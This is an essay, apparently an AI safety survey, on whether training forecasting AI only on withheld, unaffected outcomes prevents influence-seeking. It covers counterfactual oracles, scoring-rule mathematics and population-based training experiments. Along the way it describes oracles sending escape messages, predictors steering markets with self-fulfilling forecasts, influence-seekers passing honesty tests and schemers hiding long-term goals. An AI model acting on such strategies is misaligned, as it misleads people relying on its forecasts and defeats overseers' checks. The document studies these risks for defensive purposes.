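# Whether training a predictor only on outcomes it could not affect stops it from seeking influence

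## How a predictor can be trained on outcomes it could not affect

A predictor is a trained system whose only action is to output a forecast, usually a probability. AI safety researchers have been interested in such systems for years, often under the name "oracle AI", because a system that only answers questions seems less dangerous than one that acts directly in the world. But people act on the answers, so a predictor can still influence events.

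Suppose investors trust a predictor, and it forecasts that a company's shares will fall sharply by the end of the day. They sell, the shares fall, and the forecast turns out to be right. If the developers then train the predictor on that day's result, they reward it for a fall that its own forecast caused. Repeated training on such results could make the predictor influence-seeking, meaning that it chooses outputs for their effect on the world, such as moving a share price, rather than for their accuracy as forecasts.

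One way to train a predictor on outcomes it could not affect is to keep a few of its forecasts secret. Operators choose these withheld forecasts at random, show them to nobody until the event is over, and train the predictor on them alone. People can read and use the other forecasts, called released forecasts, but the predictor learns nothing from those. A forecast that nobody saw cannot have moved a share price, so every outcome in the training data is an unaffected label, meaning a recorded result that the predictor's own forecast could not have influenced. Training on such labels plainly removes one source of influence-seeking, but it is less clear whether it stops the predictor from seeking influence altogether.

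### Why honest forecasts score best, and when they stop doing so

For each question, the developers need a label y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a way to score the predicted probability p. The most common is the Brier score, which comes from Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its usual form today, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the label, (p − y)², and lower is better. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a language model that learns to forecast from questions on the prediction market Polymarket and receives a reward of 1 − (p − y)² for each answer.

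Suppose the event has a true probability q, and q stays the same whatever the predictor says. The expected Brier score of a forecast p is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term is the event's uncertainty, which the forecast cannot change. The other term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the honest forecast is the best one, and either exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse. If the true chance is 70 percent, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.21 on average, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.25, and a forecast of 1 scores 0.30.

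Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and a strictly proper one if honest reporting is the only way to get the best expected score. The logarithmic score is another example. With its sign flipped, it is the loss that developers use to train large language models on text, so the point also applies to systems that weren't built specifically to forecast.

All of this assumes that the event's probability, q, is fixed. Once people react to the forecast p, the probability becomes a function of it, f(p), and the term for the event's own uncertainty becomes f(p)(1 − f(p)), which depends on the forecast. A predictor could then improve its score by pushing the event towards certainty. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast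 is almost never the accurate one.

What would an accurate forecast even be in that situation? The natural answer is a fixed point: a forecast that is still right after people have reacted to it, so that f(p) = p. If f is continuous, at least one fixed point always exists. There may be several. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, with readers deciding whether to withdraw their money on the strength of it. They suppose that the chance of a run is

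f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the predictor announces a 10 or 90 percent chance of a run, the actual chance matches the forecast. A forecast of 60 percent also comes out right, but it is unstable. Announcing 50 percent instead lowers the chance to 47.6 percent, and announcing 70 percent raises it to 71.8 percent, so small errors move the forecast away from 60 and towards 10 or 90. The 90 percent forecast is a self-fulfilling prediction, one that comes true because people heard it. A correct forecast of tomorrow's sunrise is also a fixed point, but it isn't self-fulfilling, because people's reactions to it don't affect the sunrise.

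Economists and sociologists worried about predictions that affect their own outcomes long before anyone trained a predictor. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the argument back to 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed that nobody could publish a correct prediction about society. The sociologist Robert Merton took up the subject in the 1940s. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and Emile Grunberg with Franco Modigliani, answered Morgenstern by proving that a fixed point exists, meaning a prediction that is still correct after it is published. Their proofs left open which fixed point to publish when there are several. Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks about her startup's chances while investors listen, where 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would all be accurate once announced. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer any of the three, so the choice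 has to depend on something else, and a capable system could use that to steer towards outcomes it favours.

*Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) discusses investors with a following, such as Warren Buffett, whose picks move the market they are betting on. To test whether such investors can really predict, Levmore suggests having them make their predictions in secret. The AI version of this idea is almost a decade older and adds a way to get useful answers from the predictor.

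### The counterfactual oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The oracle maximises its reward and may be arbitrarily intelligent. At least one of its possible answers would eventually lead its users to release it from confinement, and release brings the highest reward available, so the oracle gives that answer. If the operators always switched it off before anyone read its answer, it would have no reason to try to escape, but it would have no reason to write anything useful either.

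Their solution is to pay the oracle only on the occasions when nobody reads the answer. One round goes as follows.

1. The operators ask about some quantity F that they can measure later, for example a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. A random draw with some small probability decides whether to erase the answer. Call the erasure event E.
4. If E happens, no human ever sees o. An automated system stores it, waits three months, looks up the price in a source that the operators named in advance, and pays the oracle a score S(F, o).
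5. If E does not happen, the oracle gets zero and shuts down. Only afterwards do the operators read the answer and use it.

The reward is therefore

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it does not, and S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)², the negative of the squared error.

The oracle's expected reward is the probability of erasure times its expected score given erasure. The oracle cannot influence the draw, so that probability is constant and does not affect which answer is best. Only the score when E happens matters. In that case nobody reads o, so F does not depend on o. This is the simple case again, where the forecast cannot affect the outcome and a proper score rewards honesty. The best answer is the expected value of F given E, which is what the share price would be, on average, if nobody ever saw the oracle's answer. An escape message gains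 nothing, because it works only if somebody reads it, and by then the oracle has already received a reward of zero and the round is over.

The erasure probability changes how fast a real system could learn, but not which answer is best. A system that withholds one forecast in a thousand gets one training example per thousand questions.

This method requires a scoring system that is safe from tampering and a myopic oracle, meaning one that optimizes only its score on the present question. The operators must also be able to grade the question when the answer stays hidden, which is a demanding requirement. For example, the oracle's answer about whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if the operators do test the treatment after an erasure, without the oracle's advice.

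Armstrong and O'Rourke also trained a small neural network this way, to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the companies' profits range from 0 to 25. If a forecast is published, the company instead earns 70 percent of that profit plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network learned only from erased rounds, and its error went to zero on those rounds but persisted on the released ones. For example, a company that would have earned 6 gets a forecast of 6, and once that is published it earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The published forecast would have had to be 10.5, the fixed point, to be right, but nothing in the training pushes the network towards it.

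So the design works as intended, but the predictor correctly describes a world in which nobody reads its answer. Heitzig thinks this is a serious defect, because anyone reading the answer already knows that premise is false. How much this matters depends on the question. It doesn't matter for a hurricane's path, which forecasts don't change. A central bank may want exactly this kind of forecast, to see where inflation would go if the bank didn't react. But a share price forecast that half the market trades on could be badly wrong, and the reader has no easy way to correct it.

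The idea has survived anyway, in more than one form. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI", suggests asking the AI to estimate the probability of an event on the assumption that its output is deleted immediately. This takes less effort than actually erasing answers, but the paper acknowledges that if the assumption contradicts everything in the training data, any probability can count as a valid answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle avoids this problem because its operators sometimes do erase the answer and record what happens next.

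### The same design as ordinary machine learning

The 2017 oracle is an idealised agent that receives a reward and maximises it, but nobody builds systems by writing a goal into them like that. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) restates the design in machine-learning terms. It has four ingredients, though Wei Dai counts three by treating independent labelling as part of supervised training.

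In supervised training, the model gives an output, a simple program computes the distance between the output and a label, and the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce that distance. No person grades the output, and during a training episode it goes only to that program. The training procedure can skip the update for released forecasts instead of giving them zero reward.

Independent labelling means that the output must not causally influence the label. The output stays in protected storage until it is compared with the label. Until then, people may freely look at the question but not the output.

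The method depends on training outcomes that no oracle's answer has influenced, and operators can easily spoil these by accident. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the random draw erases the first oracle's answer. If people read the second answer, it affects the outcome, and the first oracle's best forecast has to allow for that. The operators wanted the outcome that would occur if nobody read either answer. A commenter on Wei Dai's post raised a version that would be harder to prevent, in which several groups each build their own oracle for the stock market and make their own random draws. When one group's forecast is hidden, the others' forecasts still move prices, so the oracles learn from outcomes that their rivals have shaped. The commenter feared that they would pick up manipulative predictions from one another. The labels are still unaffected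 in the strict sense, since no oracle's forecast influenced its own label, but they no longer describe a market without oracles. The commenter suggested that all the groups share the same random draw, which competing trading firms seem unlikely to agree to.

In online learning, training never stops, so the model can adjust as the world changes. Wei Dai adds that the model might perform very badly while it adjusts.

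Random selection of training episodes is erasure under another name. To erase a forecast is to choose that question for training.

Armstrong made a further simplification the same year, after the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the design needed a reward or utility function at all. It does not. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, describes a system that just continues a sequence. It has a history h of past observations and predictions, and it outputs a prediction p of the next observation o. On some occasions the operators hide the prediction and add a special erasure message, e, to the history. The system's job is always to give the best prediction of o on the assumption that e comes next. If no information leaks out, then for any two predictions p and p′

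P(o | h, e, p) = P(o | h, e, p′),

which is the independence condition again, now with no reward in it. An ordinary sequence predictor whose outputs people read has to find a prediction that is right given that it made that prediction, and unless one understands the world very well there is no telling where such a fixed point will lie. With e in the history the loop is gone. Armstrong also points out a useful by-product: ask for the forecast with and without e, and the gap between the two gives an estimate of how much the forecast would change the outcome.

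### Why not just train on the past?

Historical data seem like a much easier way to get the same thing. If the event is already over when the predictor makes its forecast, the forecast cannot have influenced it, and nobody has to hide anything. Current forecasting systems use this approach. The training set in *Do Your Own Research* has 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. For each one, the system gets a cutoff date between 7 and 90 days before the resolution and may use only information available by then. The main technical worry is that information about the outcome will leak into the forecast, so the developers filter the search results and use only questions that postdate the release of the underlying model.

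The predictor could not have affected these labels, but in use it will face open questions about a world that has changed, and training on settled questions gives only limited evidence of how it will handle them. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano describes the standard workflow of collecting data, training a system and deploying it. He notes two familiar problems with this workflow: the old data become less relevant over time, and they contain accidental patterns that do not hold in new cases. A capable system might also be able to tell settled questions from open ones, and then its behaviour on settled questions would be weak evidence of how it would behave on open ones.

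Random withholding deals with this directly. Any question the predictor meets in use may become a training question, and the draw happens after it has answered. If the predictor cannot foresee the draw, it cannot tell the questions it trains on from the ones people rely on, so a system that behaves well on the withheld questions has to behave well on the released ones too. Christiano, who was considering human evaluators grading a sample of a system's decisions, thought this was overkill for most purposes. He was more interested in a solution that would still work in extreme cases.

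The guarantee is limited because it is statistical. If operators withhold one forecast in a hundred and the system misbehaves on one question in ten thousand, the misbehaviour appears in the training data about once in a million questions. A single released forecast could do a lot of damage before then.

Training on live questions falls somewhere in between. *FutureWorld* (2026) has a system forecast events that are still open, then rewards it with the negative Brier score once the outcomes are known. Its forecasts generally improved over eight days of this training. Training this way is much closer to actual use, but whether the forecasts can affect the labels still depends on whether anyone acts on them before the outcomes are known. The system is also not quite a pure predictor, because it sends out search queries, which the training treats as actions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting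 and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that reinforcement learning can change such intermediate steps as well as the final forecast.

### What training rewards and what the system pursues

The discussion so far has been about the outer objective, which is the score the training process uses to adjust or select the system. The trained system may also have an inner goal, which is whatever the system itself pursues, if it pursues anything. The inner goal can differ from the outer objective because training changes the system's parameters according to its performance on the training questions and cannot write a goal into the system directly. Two systems that give identical forecasts on every withheld question get identical scores, even if they work differently internally.

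Training may fail to produce a model that actually aims for a low loss on the current question, on the assumption that it is a training question. Armstrong and O'Rourke did not have to address this problem because they assumed that their oracle pursues its reward. Wei Dai included it in a list of problems that the design leaves unsolved and, in light of that list, called it wrong or misleading to describe the 2017 designs as both safe and useful.

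The discussion under the post weakened one of Wei Dai's claims for the design. The original text held that tampering with the score could not happen if the scoring program was simple and secure. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that the program runs on a physical machine in the same world as the oracle. Christiano replied that gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters to lower its loss, does not optimise for tampering, so the danger depended on the model's inner goal. Wei Dai came to agree, but noticed that this made the problem harder, because a model whose goal is to make its output match the label might try to change the label. The design would need a model that ignores any influence it has over the label, which Wei Dai thought was a rather unnatural thing for training to find. Training also leaves open what the oracle learns to predict. As *Underspecification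 of Oracle AI* points out, it could learn to predict the world as it will actually unfold, with its own forecast included, or the world as it would have been without the forecast.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) defends a design in which the effects of the predictor's own deployment never feed back into its training. The paper also lists the objection that an inner optimiser might emerge anyway and generalise in goal-directed ways that the outer objective never rewarded.

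Two claims are easy to confuse here. "Training does not reward steering" is about the procedure, and one can check it by asking whether the draw was random, whether anyone saw the withheld forecasts, and whether the scoring program was secure. "The trained system does not steer" is about what a particular system does when investors read its forecasts, which inspecting the procedure cannot settle. Either claim can be true without the other. A share-price predictor carelessly trained on released forecasts might never learn to move the market. Another, trained only on withheld forecasts, might still steer because it picked up a goal during training that a falling share price serves.

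## The case that unaffected labels remove the reason to steer

Operators cannot tell what a predictor pursues from the fact that it was trained only on outcomes it could not affect, but perhaps they don't need to. Suppose that distorting a forecast to influence events always lowers the predictor's score, and that the predictor cannot tell which forecasts will be scored. Operators can then use the score to limit how much the predictor steers without knowing its goal. This is the best argument for withholding forecasts. It is strong for training updates, but weaker for the other ways developers end up keeping one model and discarding another.

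### One event, scored two ways

Suppose an event has a 50 percent chance of happening if nobody hears a forecast, but people believe the predictor so completely that releasing a forecast of p changes the chance to p. Every released forecast is then accurate, and its expected Brier score is p(1 − p), the uncertainty that remains in the event. If operators withhold the forecast, the chance stays at 50 percent and the expected score is (p − 0.5)² + 0.25.

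| Forecast | Expected score if released | Expected score if withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Lower scores are better, so on released forecasts the predictor does best by forecasting 0 or 1 and letting the public make the forecast come true. Both score equally well, so something other than accuracy must determine whether the event happens. The ranking reverses on withheld forecasts, where the honest answer, 0.5, scores better than any other and a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.16 worse.

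People's reactions don't usually make a forecast accurate, and sometimes the best-scoring forecast is wrong. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without the extra care and 20 percent with it. The best-scoring forecast for these patients is exactly 70 percent, so they don't get the extra care. Nine in ten of them die, and the predictor's expected score is 0.13, where lower is better. With any higher forecast, they would get the extra care and most would survive, but the expected score would be worse than 0.41.

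Withholding some forecasts from doctors fixes this case. If doctors give no extra care to patients without a forecast, 90 percent of those patients die, so the best forecast for a predictor trained on their outcomes is 90 percent. When doctors do see that forecast, they step in, and the death rate falls to 20 percent. The forecast then looks badly wrong, as useful warnings often do. However, some patients have to go without the warning so that the predictor can learn, and few hospitals would accept that.

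*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the general point with a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. In the diagram for a counterfactual oracle, no path runs from the actual world to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions.

### When released forecasts slip into the training data

No real system will keep the two sets of forecasts perfectly separate. Someone might look at a withheld answer, or a database error might put last month's published forecasts into the training set. How much contamination would bring back the incentive to steer?

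Let p₀ be the unread probability, meaning the chance of the event if nobody sees the forecast, and let c be the share of training labels that come from released forecasts. If people react as in the example above, the expected training score is

c·p(1 − p) + (1 − c)[(p − p₀)² + p₀(1 − p₀)].

For c below one half, setting the derivative to zero gives the best forecast:

p* = p₀ + c(p₀ − 0.5)/(1 − 2c),

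or 0 or 1 if the formula goes past them. When p₀ is 0.5, the correction is zero and honesty stays optimal all the way up to c = 0.5. At that point every forecast scores 0.25, so honesty only ties, and with any more contamination the extremes win.

That tolerance holds only because the starting point is 50 percent. If the unread probability is 0.6 and a fifth of the labels come from released forecasts, the best forecast is about 0.633. With two fifths it is 0.8, and at four ninths it reaches 1. The best forecast always moves away from 50 percent, towards whichever outcome was already more likely. The shift is slight at realistic levels of contamination. With 1 percent of labels affected, the best forecast is 0.601.

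People might react much more sharply than this formula assumes, but the Brier score itself limits the damage. Go back to the event with an unread probability of 0.5. An honest forecast scores 0.25 on a released question whatever happens, and no forecast can score below zero, so steering gains at most 0.25 on a share c of the labels. It costs (p − 0.5)² on all the others. The best forecast therefore has to satisfy

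(1 − c)(p − 0.5)² ≤ 0.25c.

With 1 percent contamination, the prediction can be off by at most 5 percentage points, however strongly the public reacts, and with 10 percent, by at most 17. An occasional leak therefore does limited harm, at least through the incentive in the score. The logarithmic score sets no such limit, because its penalty is unbounded and a single confident mistake can outweigh many small ones.

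### What the random draw lets operators measure

Everything so far concerns the forecast that would score best, but a trained predictor may not aim for the best score. Christiano's argument in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* does not depend on that aim. Because the questions that count are drawn unpredictably, the predictor cannot behave well only on those questions, whatever it is aiming for.

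With the Brier score, one can put a number on the guarantee. The average score on withheld forecasts is

mean of (p − p₀)² + mean of p₀(1 − p₀).

The first term is the predictor's excess score, the penalty for departing from the unread probability. Because forecasts are withheld at random, the withheld ones are a fair sample of all the forecasts, so their excess also estimates how far the released forecasts depart from the unread probabilities. If the excess is 0.0004, the predictor's forecasts, including the ones people act on, typically differ from the unread probabilities by about 2 percentage points.

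This calculation does not depend on the predictor's inner goal. One predictor might have the goal of lowering the share price, another might aim only for accuracy, and a third might have no goal at all. If all three have an excess of 0.0004, none of them can be skewing its released forecasts by more than that on average, though rare, larger deviations are still possible.

Operators cannot observe the excess directly, because nobody knows p₀, but they can check for it in two ways. They can collect the withheld forecasts near 90 percent and count how often the event happened. Out of 100 such questions, the event should happen in about 90, give or take 3, if the predictor is honest. If the predictor gives 0.9 when the unread probability is 0.5, the event should happen in about 50. Operators can also run a second predictor on the same withheld questions and compare scores. The events' own uncertainty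 is the same for both predictors, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

The calculation also assumes that the predictor outputs only the number the operators score. If it adds an explanation, the explanation could frighten investors even when the number is the predictor's true estimate, and the Brier score wouldn't reflect that. The limit also applies only to shading, and a forecast can move a market without being shaded.

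The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the draw covers every question. Withholding a hurricane warning or a sepsis alert could lead to deaths, so operators will be tempted to exempt high-stakes questions. A predictor could then learn that nobody grades it on those questions, and the guarantee would cover only the ones where steering matters least.

### What the training update gives credit for

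The same case can be made from how training assigns credit. On this view, self-fulfilling predictions are a problem because training rewards a forecast for a result that the forecast caused. Withholding the forecast would prevent this, because the forecast could then not affect the result.

How much the bookkeeping matters depends on the learning rule. In reinforcement learning, the predictor tries various forecasts and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If the reward is one minus the Brier score, a released forecast of 0.9 in the 50 percent example gets an average reward of 0.91, while an honest 0.5 gets 0.75, so training moves the predictor towards 0.9 and beyond. When forecasts are withheld, 0.9 gets an average of 0.59 and 0.5 still gets 0.75, so training moves the predictor back towards 0.5.

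Ordinary supervised learning treats the label as fixed. The update is proportional to p − y, the gap between forecast and label, and does not include the forecast's effect on y. In the same example, a released forecast of 0.9 produces labels that average 0.9, so the average update is zero and moves the predictor neither towards certainty nor back to 0.5. In the intensive care example, the forecast never settles, because it rises until it triggers the extra care, falls when the patients survive, and rises again when they start to die.

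Released forecasts can therefore spoil training even where they don't reward steering. With an unaffected label, both learning rules push the forecast towards p₀, so developers don't need to work out which rule describes their system.

A very capable model could surely work out that self-fulfilling predictions exist, even if training had never rewarded one. But knowing that a forecast can move a market is different from aiming to move it. A predictor that acts on this knowledge scores worse on the withheld questions, so a motive to steer would have to come from something other than the scores.

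Hudson lists four ways steering could arise even though no gradient runs through a forecast's effect on the world. The model might search for the forecast with the best expected score. It might learn from historical data and then generalise badly to a setting where it has influence. Developers might build the model by some process other than gradient updates, or other pressures, such as population-based training or economic competition, might select it. Withholding directly addresses the search case because a search for the best expected score on a withheld question ends at p₀. Selection pressures are harder to address because they can reward a model for consequences that aren't reflected in the label on the question it is answering.

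### Selection across questions

A forecast released on Monday can affect Tuesday's label, even if Tuesday's own forecast is withheld and cannot. If Monday's forecast calms the market, Tuesday's withheld question gets easier, though each label is still unaffected by the forecast it scores. Whether a predictor can benefit from this depends on whether anything in its development adds up results across days.

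A commenter named Ofer gave an example in the discussion under Wei Dai's post. After each question, the algorithm replaces all the model's parameters with random ones if the model failed, and leaves them unchanged if it succeeded. Each decision depends only on the current question. But models that make future questions easier survive longer, so after a long run the current model will probably be one of them.

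Suppose an honest predictor passes 90 percent of its questions and so lasts for ten on average. A predictor that uses its released forecasts to keep the world predictable passes 99.9 percent and lasts for a thousand. If only one random model in a hundred steers like this, a steering model will still be in use about half the time. This holds even if the operators test the models only on withheld forecasts, because the released ones have already shaped the later questions.

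Wei Dai pointed out in the same thread that gradient descent on a single question moves away from parameters that do worse on that question, even if they do better on later ones. Ofer came to agree that the argument fails for gradient descent, though it may still apply to evolutionary algorithms. Christiano replied that Ofer's algorithm optimises total performance and ignores the boundaries between questions, whereas most commonly used algorithms are known to optimise performance within each question, at least roughly.

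Wei Dai wanted a way to tell in advance which algorithms are safe. Christiano had no mechanical test, but suggested asking whether the algorithm is more likely to produce a model with the worrying property. If the property is "acts so as to raise its future scores", the answer is clearly yes for Ofer's algorithm, while ordinary reinforcement learning has no obvious mechanism for producing it. The question is reasonable to ask about any training pipeline, but answering it relies on somebody spotting the mechanism.

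Carlsmith also warns, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, that training may pressure a model to optimise over a longer period than the natural unit developers call an episode, such as a game of chess or, here, a single forecasting question. Finding out whether it does requires looking at the details of the training process and preferably running experiments.

### Population-based training

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built small tasks in which a model can do better by changing its future inputs, and checked which training methods produce models that exploit this. They call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the training method gives the model no tendency to follow it.

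They mainly suspected population-based training, which trains many models side by side. At regular intervals it ranks them, overwrites the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The copies include the models' parameters, so behavior that raises a model's rank can spread to other models.

In the first task, the model predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so predicting zero for both is the best it can do on the current step. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops being random at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the model's average squared error on the current step. As in the Monday and Tuesday problem, no prediction affects the number it is scored against. Models trained by plain gradient descent almost never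 predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, but models trained with population-based training and a large population often did.

The second task was a prisoner's dilemma that a model plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithm to count only the immediate reward, so a myopic model should always defect. The ordinary algorithm again passed the test, but population-based training often produced models that mostly cooperated. Larger populations and shorter intervals between rankings made this more common.

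Cooperation emerged even when the ranking took place after every step, so the outer loop looking further ahead can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the ranking also picks up a correlation. A model that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago and is now collecting the reward for that, so it ranks higher while it is cooperating. Their control experiments support both explanations. A different outer loop, which added up rewards over a fixed number of steps, produced cooperation only when that number was greater than one. And Q-learning, which estimates an action's value by averaging past rewards, settled on cooperation in 10 of 30 runs with no outer loop. Those runs used a specially arranged start, and without it the model always learned to defect.

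The tested remedy, context swapping, moves each model to a different copy of the environment at every step. A model that makes the next step easier then helps whichever model arrives next and gains no advantage over it. Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly normal levels in both tasks, but cooperation still occurred up to 20 percent of the time when ten models were ranked at every step.

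Context swapping did not help in Krueger and colleagues' third experiment, a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article raises that user type's interest in similar ones, and users who like what they see come back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster. At the same accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training, but only above 60 percent accuracy, so the weaker recommenders seem not to have learned to exploit these effects. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping was unsuited to this task because the simulated user populations become so different that a good recommender for one is a poor one for another.

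These are toy tasks, and the researchers designed them to reward steering. Still, they show that adding an outer loop can produce a different kind of model even when the score and the labels stay the same. A withholding rule that governs only the training updates does not prevent this.

A forecasting company could do better than the simulations, because all its candidate models can answer the same questions about the same world. If one candidate's released forecasts calm the market, its rivals' questions get easier too, and it gains nothing in the ranking. Hudson proves a similar result for predictors that advise a decision maker. If their scores are zero-sum, so that one predictor's gain is another's loss, none has an incentive to influence the decision. The proof assumes they all know the true probabilities, so a candidate with private knowledge might still gain by steering events towards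 the subjects it knows best.

The operators also have to hide all the candidates' answers at the same time. Otherwise, any they publish will affect the labels, just as a second oracle's answer would.

### Choosing a model by how it does in use

Developers also make choices outside the training algorithm. Suppose a company saves several checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different stages of training, deploys each for a month, and keeps the one whose forecasts came true most often. In the 50 percent example, a checkpoint that forecasts 0.9 scores 0.09 in use and an honest one scores 0.25. The company therefore keeps the checkpoint that steers, even if it used only withheld forecasts to compute training updates. If it had compared the two on withheld forecasts, they would have scored 0.41 and 0.25, and it would have kept the honest one.

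The risk from selecting among models depends on where the steering comes from. If it arises by chance, choosing once among a few checkpoints can't do much to spread it. Suppose one checkpoint in ten thousand happens to steer well. Picking the best of 16 then gives at most a 16 in ten thousand chance of getting one. Population-based training is more dangerous because it repeats the choice many times and each generation inherits from the last. Carlsmith considers a looser form of selection, in which researchers try various learning algorithms and keep whatever works best. He thinks this pressure is generally weak enough, compared with gradient descent, to ignore.

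Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, takes these choices more seriously, because a model might be trying to get chosen. Its argument builds on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which treats an AI as a collection of "cognitive patterns", or computations inside the model that affect its behaviour. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes it to be selected. The causes of selection include training rewards, the tests developers run before release, and their decisions to retrain or drop a model.

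Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes three types of AI that would do well under such selection because they want selection itself, or something very close to it. A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high reward for the current training episode. A return-on-the-action seeker wants whatever reinforces the single action it is taking. A deployment influence-seeker wants to be the system that does the work after release, and will give up reward to achieve that. "Influence" here means only influence over what the deployed AI does, which a model could want without caring about share prices.

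The two reward-driven types are equivalent in a predictor that makes one forecast per question, since each question has one action and one score. Both try to get the best score on the current question, and that score counts only if the operators have withheld the forecast, so both answer p₀. Redwood worries that some reward-seekers will act on other motives instead once they believe they are no longer in training. Choosing at random which forecasts to withhold gives them no reason to believe this, because every forecast has the same chance of counting.

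The deployment influence-seeker's behavior depends on how the developers choose which predictor to deploy. If they go by withheld scores alone, its best plan is to forecast honestly. If they go by accuracy in use, customer satisfaction or profit, it has a reason to make its released forecasts come true or to tell customers what they like to hear, even if it was trained only on unaffected labels.

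Redwood Research adds that developers can select for influence-seekers by accident. They might run an "honest test", which truthfully offers an AI full control of its own training in an isolated container to see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker would take the offer if it believed it, and the developers would notice. An influence-seeker would decline, because getting caught could stop the developers from releasing it. If developers keep discarding the models that fail, they may end up with an influence-seeker that has learned to pass the test.

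A forecasting company can inspect its AI more reliably than most companies can. An AI that writes code can pass an inspection and still do bad work where nobody looks. A predictor inspected on forecasts withheld at random can pass only if those forecasts are accurate, and since it can't distinguish them from the rest, it has to be accurate on nearly all its forecasts.

*Fitness-Seekers* deals with idealised cases, and a real model would probably have mixed motives. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) argues that fitness-seekers are mostly safer than schemers, which want selection only as a means to some long-term goal. Fitness-seekers can often be satisfied with few resources, tend not to cooperate with other copies of themselves, and usually reveal their motives early. The deployment influence-seeker fits this description least. The same analysis warns that motives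 can change after release, for example when copies of a model share a memory. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (also May 2026) concedes that this selection model leaves out an AI's own reflection, which might matter more than selection. Both concerns are smaller for a predictor that answers each question afresh and keeps no notes.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) tentatively estimates that near-future AIs that pursue reward at all have a 55 percent chance of caring only about the current episode, a 25 percent chance of caring about later reward and hiding it so that training won't change them, and a 20 percent chance of caring about later reward without hiding it. It includes the last possibility because training may put little pressure on such motives when episodes don't interact. Random withholding adds some of that pressure,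 because a predictor that shades today's forecast to make tomorrow's question easier scores worse whenever today's forecast is one of those withheld.

Operators could extend the withholding rule to most of these choices by comparing checkpoints and finished models only on withheld forecasts, using the same questions over the same period. Consequence-invariant training formally requires something similar, that no update or selection depend on what deploying the predictor would bring about. This requirement would be hard to meet fully because customers see only released forecasts. Whatever training rules the companies follow, one whose predictor seems uncannily accurate will win business from one whose predictor is honest but seems less accurate.

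Even the strictest rule against training on outcomes the predictor could affect would not select against a schemer. The behavioural selection model makes this point about a similar precaution, in which developers reward an AI only for how it works and not for the outcomes. Schemers do just as well then, because they do whatever gets them selected. Likewise, a predictor that wanted a market crash next year would forecast honestly for as long as honest forecasts kept it in use.

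## The case that many different goals fit the same labels

A predictor whose goal is a market crash next year can give the same answer to every training question as one that only reports what it believes. Their scores would be identical, so updates based on those scores cannot favor one over the other.

People who doubt that unaffected labels make a predictor safe point out that different goals can fit the same labels. If no forecast ever influenced a training label, the training data contain no example of how to behave when a forecast does influence the outcome. The labels therefore don't determine what the predictor will do in that situation.

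Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein give the fullest version of the argument in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. They mostly consider a predictor that learns from historical data. Many policies, meaning rules for turning questions into forecasts, would reach the lowest possible loss, but those policies behave differently once people start reading the forecasts.

### Predicting one world while steering another

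A predictor trained on last year's share prices has seen only prices that its forecasts didn't affect. It might have become a factual predictor, which forecasts what will really happen, including any effect of its own forecast, or a counterfactual predictor, which forecasts what would happen if it had no influence. The two would make the same forecasts for last year's prices, but they could make very different ones for next month's prices if investors read them. Hudson and Treutlein add an intermediate case, a predictor that expects investors to read an oracle's forecast but doesn't realise that it is that oracle.

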